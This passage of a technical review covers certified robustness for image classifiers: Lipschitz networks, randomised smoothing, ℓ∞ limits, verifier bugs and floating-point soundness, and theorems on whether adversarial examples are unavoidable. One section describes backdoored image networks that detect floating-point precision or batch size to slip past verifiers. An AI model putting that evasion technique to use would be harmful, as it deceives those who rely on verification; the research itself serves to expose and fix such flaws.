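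At the much smaller radius of 36/255, a separately trained LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 41.2% and a clean accuracy of 57.0%. Hu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 3 points, which is roughly the gain in certified accuracy over an earlier network trained only on real photographs (37.6%). The same type of earlier network reached 40.7% when its training included generated images, and LipNeXt's gain over that result is 0.5 points.

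On CIFAR-10, they trained LipNeXt both with and without images from a diffusion model. The table gives certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
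| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Trained without generated images, the larger network did better on clean images but slightly worse at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attributed this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset, and added the generated images to counter it.

These percentages are much higher than the roughly 35% that verifiers certify on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ at 8/255, but the attacker here is far weaker. Changing every colour value in an image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while 108/255 is only about 0.42.

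### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can take any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new classifier g from it. For an input x, g outputs the class that f is most likely to give when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of x.

Lécuyer and colleagues first proved a robustness guarantee for this construction, using differential privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that such a guarantee can have. Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

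R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. In practice, researchers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, the most that could be left for any other class, and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The noise itself is much larger, typically moving an ImageNet photograph by an ℓ2 distance of about 194.

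### Why a small change cannot flip the vote

If an attacker moves the input by δ, the noisy copies form a cloud around x + δ instead of x. The proof uses only the fact that f returns A on at least 99% of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that satisfy this condition, it considers the worst one, which returns A on the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud.

The worst classifier answers A at points that are much more likely under the original cloud than under the shifted one, because these points contribute a lot to the required 99% but little to the vote for A after the attack. Choosing points by the ratio of these two likelihoods is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with its boundary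 at right angles to δ.

If 99% of the original cloud is on the A side, the boundary is 2.326σ from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by the length of δ, and A keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. With σ = 0.5, an attack of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes, while an attack of length 1.2 can reduce its share to 47%.

This argument also shows that nobody can improve the formula without learning more about f, because f might be that linear classifier. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing does not change its answers, and the formula with exact probabilities gives the true distance to the boundary.

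Smoothing is another way of imposing a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues note a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the votes is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the input. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p_A) by 1/σ gives the same radius as before. This bound comes from the noise and holds for any network being smoothed, unlike LipNeXt's bound, which comes from the weights.

### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. Their procedure first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many f assigns to that class, and calculates a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains.

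To get a lower bound of 0.99, the top class needs about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. If it received the same share of only 1,000 votes, or 991, the bound would be about 0.98, and for σ = 0.5 the radius would fall from 1.16 to about 1.0.

The number of samples also limits the radius for even the best model. Suppose f gives the same answer on every possible input, so that the true radius is infinite. All n samples then agree. But if p_A were slightly below 1, all n would still agree with probability p_Aⁿ, so sampling can rule out only values of p_A for which this probability is below α. The best possible lower bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.999931, and

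R ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(0.999931) ≈ 3.81σ.

With noise of σ = 0.5, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 1.9. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 2.2 (4.35σ). More noise would also raise it, but would make the images harder to recognise.

For the same reason, smoothing an ordinary classifier does not work well. The theorem holds for any f, but a network trained only on clean photographs gives unreliable answers on noisy ones, so p_A is low. Cohen and colleagues trained a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, on noisy photographs. At the noise level that worked best for each radius, the smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%, and a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute on one GPU.

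Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit abstention because the theorem rules out only a different answer. Even inside the certified radius, a change to the image may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid most of the sampling. They replaced the inner layers with a linear approximation around the image, estimated how noise would spread the scores, and drew samples from that approximate distribution without running the network again. They reported certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. But their confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution.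 A certificate for the smoothed network itself would also need a bound on how far the approximation is from the network's real behaviour.

### Removing the noise first

Since the theorem holds for any base classifier, f can combine a denoiser that cleans up the noisy copy with an ordinary classifier that labels the result. Salman and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020, using denoisers they trained themselves. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser and did no training.

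A diffusion model learns to recover images from mixtures √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise, where α depends on the step number. To match noise of size σ, they chose the step where (1 − α)/α = σ². For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, this gives α = 0.8. They multiplied the noisy image by √α, ran the diffusion model once, and passed its estimate of the clean image to the classifier.

The usual many-step process produces sharper images, but each step adds fresh noise, and the model can fill in details that were not in the original. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on the blurrier images from a single step.

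The ImageNet experiments used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1, compared with about 57% and 45% for the best earlier methods. The corresponding clean accuracies were 82.8% and 77.1%. The advantage disappeared at larger radii. At radius 3, the diffusion method certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for a method that trained its networks specifically for smoothing.

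Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model invents content when an image is very noisy. Sampling may also have contributed, because they drew only 10,000 copies per photograph. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, at most 3 of these copies can get a different label if a radius of 3 is to be certified. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be about 100.

The purification defences that later attacks broke did not compute a certified radius, even when they took a majority vote. In smoothing, even an attacker who knows everything about the denoiser cannot change g's answer within the certified radius.

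Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) refine this method in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They point out that the denoised image differs from the original by σ times the error in the estimated noise, so the classifier sees images unlike those it was trained on. They use a procedure like PGD to search for noise that leads to the worst mistakes after denoising, then train the classifier on the results. They report the highest certified ℓ2 accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 2022 method is still a common baseline, for example in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

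### Why smoothing is weak under ℓ∞

A change of ε in each of d values has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R is also an ℓ∞ certificate of radius R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, and the radius of 1.16 from the earlier example covers changes of up to about 5/255 per value. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, and the same radius covers less than 1/255 per value.

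Covering ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 on ImageNet would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and would hide almost all of the photograph.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. In early 2020, three groups independently proved that this hope fails for ℓ∞ and for every other ℓp norm with p above 2. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution for every value. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no ℓ∞ certificate can be larger than

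σ / (2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the input's d values. If independent noise with standard deviation σ is added to each value, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, because it partly cancels out. An attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εd, since nothing cancels. This shift equals the standard deviation of the noise in the sum once ε is about σ/√d, however the noise is distributed.

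With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the bound is about 7.07σ/√d, while Gaussian noise achieves 2.33σ/√d, so changing the noise could increase the radius at most about threefold. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, the bound is 2.3/255.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence. They reasoned that the noise must look nearly the same after any shift the attacker may make, because otherwise some base classifier could tell the shifted noise from the original and change its vote. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance of the noise must therefore grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values. They concluded that using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

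*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result. If the certificate uses only how often each label comes up, the ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can usefully certify is at most of order 1/√d. This holds for any noise distribution, even one that changes from input to input. The choice of noise does help for ℓ1 distance. When Yang and colleagues replaced Laplace noise with uniform noise, certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ1 radius 4 rose from 14% to 25%.

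These theorems limit proofs that treat the base classifier as a black box. They do not show that smoothed classifiers are vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, and a proof that used the network's weights could certify a larger radius. The loss is also smaller when the extra dimensions come from higher resolution because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images tolerate more noise. A 224-by-224 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 56-by-56 one, so √d is 4 times as large. But averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can also be 4 times as large, and in this idealised case the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

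*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) adds different amounts of noise to different pixels and reports relative improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. When the noise is Gaussian, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends further along pixels with more noise. The size of the largest ordinary norm ball inside it still depends on the pixel with the least noise, and the formula for ℓ∞ still divides by √d.

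### Cost, certainty and accuracy

The table compares the ImageNet results at ℓ2 radius 1.

| | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Smoothed ResNet-50 | Smoothing with a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 41.0% | 57% | 77.1% |
| Certified accuracy | 22.4% | 37% | 54.3% |
| Noisy copies per certificate | None | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a certificate is wrong | None, apart from rounding errors | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% at the usual setting |

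Smoothing is clearly more accurate. Comparing LipNeXt with the diffusion method is somewhat unfair, because Carlini and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on more data. But the 2019 ResNet-50 had no such advantage, and it certified many more photographs than LipNeXt despite being much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion method with a fine-tuned classifier certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, while the best LipNeXt certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255.

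Certifying an image takes far less computation with LipNeXt than with the diffusion model and classifier. On CIFAR-10, those two models together processed 825 noisy copies per second on one A100 GPU. At that speed, 100,000 copies take about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes about two weeks. LipNeXt needs one pass per image, so a system could calculate a certificate along with every answer it gives. But LipNeXt requires more training. Carlini and colleagues got their ImageNet results without training anything, while LipNeXt needs its own architecture and training method. One pass through the training data took the 2-billion-parameter network the equivalent of about 18 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

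Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate (α) makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance would take many more samples. The second claim is weak, because with 100,000 samples, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.81σ to about 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on α.

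## Can a robustness proof be wrong in practice?

A certified image can still have an adversarial example within its certified radius. The theorem behind the certificate may describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. The program that applies the theorem may have a bug. Or the program may correctly prove a statement other than the one its user needs.

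### How rounding breaks a bound

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. The order matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and the software library, the processor and the number of images processed together can all change the order of addition.

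Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding occurs both when the verifier computes its bounds and when the network runs. The verifier can account for its own rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact result. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2025, does this. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume exact arithmetic throughout.

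An interval that contains the exact result may not contain the deployed network's output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove this with simple sums in *No Soundness in the Real World*. One example adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. The exact answer is 512, and 64-bit arithmetic also gives 512 in that order because no step needs rounding. A verifier that adds in that order and rounds outward therefore gets an interval containing only 512. But a computer that starts with 2⁵³, adds the ones one at a time and then subtracts 2⁵³ gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³ each time.

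If the verifier also started with 2⁵³, outward rounding would give the interval from 0 to 1,024, which contains both answers. This kind of bound is reliable when the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition as the deployed network. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, the verifier would need to find the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

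### Networks that detect where they are running

Szász and colleagues used such sums to build backdoors. They added a neuron that computes one of the sums to an MNIST network trained to resist small ℓ∞ changes. If the computer running the network gets a different result for this sum than the verifier does, it triggers the backdoor regardless of the input image, and the network starts giving wrong answers.

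One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another ran on a GPU using PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. It got 98.11% right when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% right when it processed them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tried eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. Every configuration missed the backdoor that detects precision and the backdoor based on 512 ones. All ten caught the easiest backdoor. Four caught a backdoor of intermediate difficulty, but the researchers attributed those four detections to luck.

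These results show that the verifiers do not cover every deployment, but some of the attacks are easier to avoid than others. A user can defeat the precision backdoor by verifying the network at the precision used in deployment. The backdoor based on 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. Testing the deployed system on ordinary images would also expose a network with 0.11% accuracy, though an attacker could design a backdoor that does less obvious damage. The order of addition is harder to control than precision, since even a change in batch size can alter it.

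### Rounding and Lipschitz certificates

Lipschitz certificates might be safer, because the Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how fast the output changes, and this slack might absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on three networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. The false certificates Murray found in 32-bit arithmetic had radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual ℓ2 radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a PGD search found no adversarial example for any certified test image.

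Murray then altered the networks. In the MNIST network, Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the network barely changes and its Lipschitz constant stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors overwhelm small differences between the class scores. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of the certified images. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the images certified for CIFAR-10.

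Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not help, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Murray's solution is to bound the rounding error separately and to certify an image only if

margin − K·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in exact arithmetic. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the image itself, where the certifier evaluates the margin, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at every other input in the ball. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates Murray found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii.

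The table shows how much this lowers certified accuracy for the unaltered networks in 32-bit arithmetic. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the rounding error, which gives a tighter bound.

| Dataset | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
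| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

ERAN, an earlier verifier that also allows for rounding in the network, lost far more certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray used a setting that underestimates the rounding error. Neither tool lost any certificates for networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither could certify any images for those that run in 16-bit arithmetic.

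### Bugs in certifiers and verifiers

Rounding inside the certifier can do even more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021. They built a toy network with one input x and two outputs, w·x and −w·x, where w is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The network's answer changes at x = 0, so it is not robust near that point. The difference between the outputs has a Lipschitz constant of 2w, but the certifier computed 0, presumably because the square of such a small weight rounds to zero. It therefore certified every output as robust at every radius.

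The same certifier had an ordinary programming error. It estimated how much a layer stretches its input by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights and scaling the result back to length 1. To avoid division by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, which made the estimate too low for layers with small weights.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the error by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubling those in the next, which does not change the network's predictions. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. Another error made the program certify any input for which the network scored all classes equally, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary.

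False proofs are hard to notice, because a claim that no counterexample exists may go unchallenged until someone finds one. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of small vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems with known counterexamples. They trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point inside a norm ball, while using adversarial training to make them robust elsewhere in the ball. They kept only the points that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and any verifier that certifies one of these cases as robust is wrong.

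The test exposed errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Marabou reported proofs for 19 of the 20 planted cases in the transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made errors on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each group of neighbouring values with their average. For one such network, both tools reported proofs in all nine planted cases when they split on ReLUs. They shared a software library that treated each averaging window as starting where the previous one ends. Because both tools used this faulty code, their agreement was weak evidence that a proof was correct. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

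No tool returned a false result on the plain ReLU networks in the test, whether convolutional or fully connected. Bugs seem most likely in the code that handles less common layers, where fewer people have compared results.

How much these failures matter depends on where a network comes from. For someone who trains their own network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding seems to matter little at the usual radii, although the evidence is a failed search on three small networks. Bugs are a greater concern, because the pooling error could have produced false bounds for any network with that kind of layer. Someone who downloads a network has more reason to worry. Tobler and colleagues describe how an attacker could post a network online with a claim of robustness that the faulty certifier appears to confirm.

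### Counting wrong answers in the competition

Kaulen and colleagues report that at VNN-COMP 2025, SobolBox gave 55 incorrect or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT gave five and CORA gave two. An answer counts as unsupported if it claims a counterexample without providing a valid input. The other four tools, including α,β-CROWN, had no such answers. SobolBox had the most because it samples inputs and refines the most extreme results instead of trying to prove anything. Its claims that no counterexample exists are, in its own description, "high-confidence but unsound". NeuralSAT made its five errors while settling more than 2,400 problems.

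The organisers also scored the tools under a looser rule, which accepted counterexamples that missed the stated condition by up to 10⁻⁶. Errors then rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. Each tool's count of accepted proofs fell by the same number as its errors rose, so the extra errors were answers that had counted as correct proofs under the strict rule.

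Some of those proofs may have been valid. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 1, and the output's highest value is 0.9999995. A verifier can correctly prove the property, but under the looser rule the input that gives this value counts as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that, with such a tolerance, two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

The organisers had tried the looser rule because some counterexamples stopped working on different hardware. The same input gave a slightly different output on the evaluation machine, enough to satisfy the property again. In 2026 they began requiring inputs to meet the stated limits exactly and recomputing every output with fixed software versions. A counterexample whose output misses the condition by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but the organisers no longer use it to mark another tool's proof as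 wrong. Results are now reproducible, although a case very close to the boundary could still be judged differently on another system.

To catch false proofs directly, the 2025 competition also included problems with known answers from a version of SoundnessBench and from the networks built from logic puzzles.

### Checking the checker

One remedy is for a verifier to write out its reasoning as a proof that a separate program can check. A bug in the verifier then does no harm as long as the checker is correct. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers are each tied to a particular base verifier, so they cannot test most other tools.

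Researchers can also prove that the certifier's own code is correct. Tobler and colleagues did this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking proofs about programs. Their certifier uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no uncontrolled rounding errors. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.22 percentage points below that of Leino and colleagues' unverified program.

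The main drawbacks of a formally verified certifier are the labour and computing time it requires. Tobler and colleagues estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it took 19 hours to compute the Lipschitz bounds for the CIFAR-10 network. It then takes about 8 milliseconds per image. Murray later obtained almost identical bounds in 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic for the slowest step and tracking the rounding error.

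A verified certifier guarantees only what its specification states. The Dafny specification describes a network that computes in exact arithmetic, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledged that real networks do not. Murray's false certificates came from the certifier verified against this specification, even though it worked as specified.

Murray's theorems cover the rounding, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked their proofs. But the experiments used a separate certifier, a Python program of about 2,000 lines that has not been formally proved correct. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with AI tools and then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The audit matters because Rocq can check that a proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the theorem is the one they meant to prove.

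Verifiers can also misread the property they are supposed to prove. Until recently, the format VNN-COMP used for properties had no fully defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. A new version of the format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, and every benchmark in that year's regular track used it.

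## Do theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable?

Existence theorems, unlike certificates, show that adversarial examples must exist for certain data or certain networks. In 2018, four research groups argued that when inputs have many dimensions and a classifier makes even a few mistakes, almost every input may be close to one that the classifier gets wrong. They relied on a geometric property called concentration of measure.

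### How a few errors can be close to everything

A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it gets wrong. If an attacker can move an input by up to a distance ε, the inputs at risk are those in the error region or within ε of it. A distribution is concentrated if almost all inputs are at risk wherever the errors are, provided the errors are not too rare.

Standard Gaussian data are concentrated. Suppose an input has 3,072 values, like a CIFAR-10 image, and each value comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has length √3072, or about 55. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, start from a theorem of the 1970s about such data, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the error region has probability α, the share of inputs within ℓ2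 distance ε of it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability on the normal curve. For a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With ε = 2.33 the formula gives Φ(0), so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, about 4% of their typical length. With ε = 4.65, the share is 99%.

The distances are so short because the data have a standard deviation of only 1 in any single direction, even though a typical input is 55 from the centre. A flat boundary 2.33 from the centre cuts off 1% of the inputs, and by the theorem, no other error region of that size is harder to reach. The argument does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. If a classifier were instead wrong on the 1% of inputs farthest from the centre, half of all inputs would be within about 1.65 of an error, because distances from the centre have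 a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

The 2018 papers proved versions of this result under different assumptions about the data. Gilmer and colleagues studied points spread evenly over a sphere. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the argument to any concentrated distribution. Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a smooth function turns Gaussian random numbers into images.

### What the theorems assume about images

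The fourth paper dealt with data more like images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, considered inputs whose values all lie between 0 and 1. They took a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible inputs. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

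1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the class's highest density relative to that of images with random values. If the class consists of such images, U is 1, and ε = 1 is enough to make at least 99.97% of them vulnerable.

Real images are far more clustered than random noise, which makes their maximum density, U, enormous. Suppose a class were random noise with every value below 0.5. Its density would be 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18. That is roughly ten times the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 in every value.

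The result is even weaker under ℓ∞. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative probability even for random images, so it provides no information about the most common threat model. Shafahi and colleagues show that some regions really do grow that slowly under ℓ∞, so the weakness does not come only from their proof. Their definition also counts an image as an adversarial example when the attacker has truly changed its class, so even a perfect classifier is vulnerable wherever two classes lie close together.

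Shafahi et al. also argue that the number of dimensions does not in itself cause vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. If the blocks are two pixels wide, an image has four times as many dimensions, but its ℓ2 length and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier both exactly double, so the attack gets no easier relative to the image. Classifiers with ordinary training did become more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. Since the best possible classifier does not, the fault must lie in their training. With adversarial training, the tolerated change doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

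Enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels were also much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

### Measuring the concentration of real images

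Researchers can test whether real images are concentrated. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for an error region that contains a given share of images but has few others nearby. If they find one, then, apart from sampling error, concentration alone cannot force a classifier to be more vulnerable than one that errs only in that region. The search may also miss such a region, so failing to find one does not show that none exists.

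For ℓ∞ attacks, Mahloujifar and colleagues grouped similar images into dense clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then counted how many separate test images fell in the region or within the attack radius of it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, they matched the 12.7% clean error of the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues and found a region that put 29.21% of images at risk. Published attacks on that network had succeeded on 52.96% of images. On MNIST the two figures were much closer, 8.28% and 10.70%, and they thought that the network might be near the limit.

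Prescott and colleagues overturned that impression with a better search. They used error regions with a single flat boundary, for which the distance to any image has a simple formula. They first checked the method on Gaussian data with a known answer of 84.13% and got 84.18%. On the same data, the earlier method found only regions whose enlargement covered everything. For CIFAR-10 with a clean error of about 5%, the new search found a region that put 6.28% of images at risk, compared with 18.13% for the earlier method. For MNIST, the share fell from 7.24% to 1.75%.

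An error region can be this hard to reach if, for example, a classifier is wrong only on the brightest 5% of photographs. Photographs differ widely in overall brightness, and an attacker limited to 8/255 can raise it by only 3% of the full range, which is too little to move most photographs into the brightest 5%. In Gaussian noise with independent pixels, by contrast, the average brightness hardly varies, so a small change to every pixel is enough to move most images into the brightest 5%.

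On these estimates, concentration forces at most about one percentage point of extra error on CIFAR-10. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of vulnerability on the datasets they tested. However, their argument uses a hypothetical robust classifier that gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen region, and nobody knows how to train such a classifier.

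Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, tried to make the limit more realistic. They proved that for two Gaussian classes, the hardest error region to reach lies at the far end of one class, away from the other. Any sensible classifier would get those inputs right and make its mistakes near the border between the classes. They therefore allowed only error regions containing enough ambiguous images, and measured ambiguity using labels that several people had given to each CIFAR-10 test image:

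label uncertainty = 1 − (share choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

If an image is officially labeled a cat, and 60% of people call it a cat and 30% a dog, its label uncertainty is 0.7. Label uncertainty averaged below 0.1 across all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 across the images that leading robust models got wrong. When Zhang and Evans required misclassified images to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17, their estimated limit on robustness for models with at least 8% clean error fell from 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%.

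| Estimate | Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean error, at least | Estimated highest robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the trained model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% | 91.72% | 89.30% |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.7% | 70.79% | 47.04% |
| Prescott and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 98.25% | – |
| Prescott and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 93.72% | – |
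| Zhang and Evans, with label uncertainty | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8% | About 82% | 66% |

Zhang and Evans's method does not prove that 82% is an upper limit, though they describe it as the most one can hope for. The method places boxes one at a time, choosing the best position at each step, and a more thorough search might find a region that is harder to reach. The 2019 estimates rose in this way.

### Networks with random weights

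A second family of theorems makes no assumption about how images are distributed. These theorems concern networks with random weights, as networks have before training. In a linear classifier with d standard Gaussian weights, the score of an input x is typically about as large as the length of x, and the weight vector has length about √d. The distance from x to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is typically about ‖x‖/√d. When x has 3,072 coordinates, an attacker needs to change it by only about 1/55 of its length.

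According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham extended this result in 2020 to fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before. By 2023, other researchers had removed all restrictions on width.

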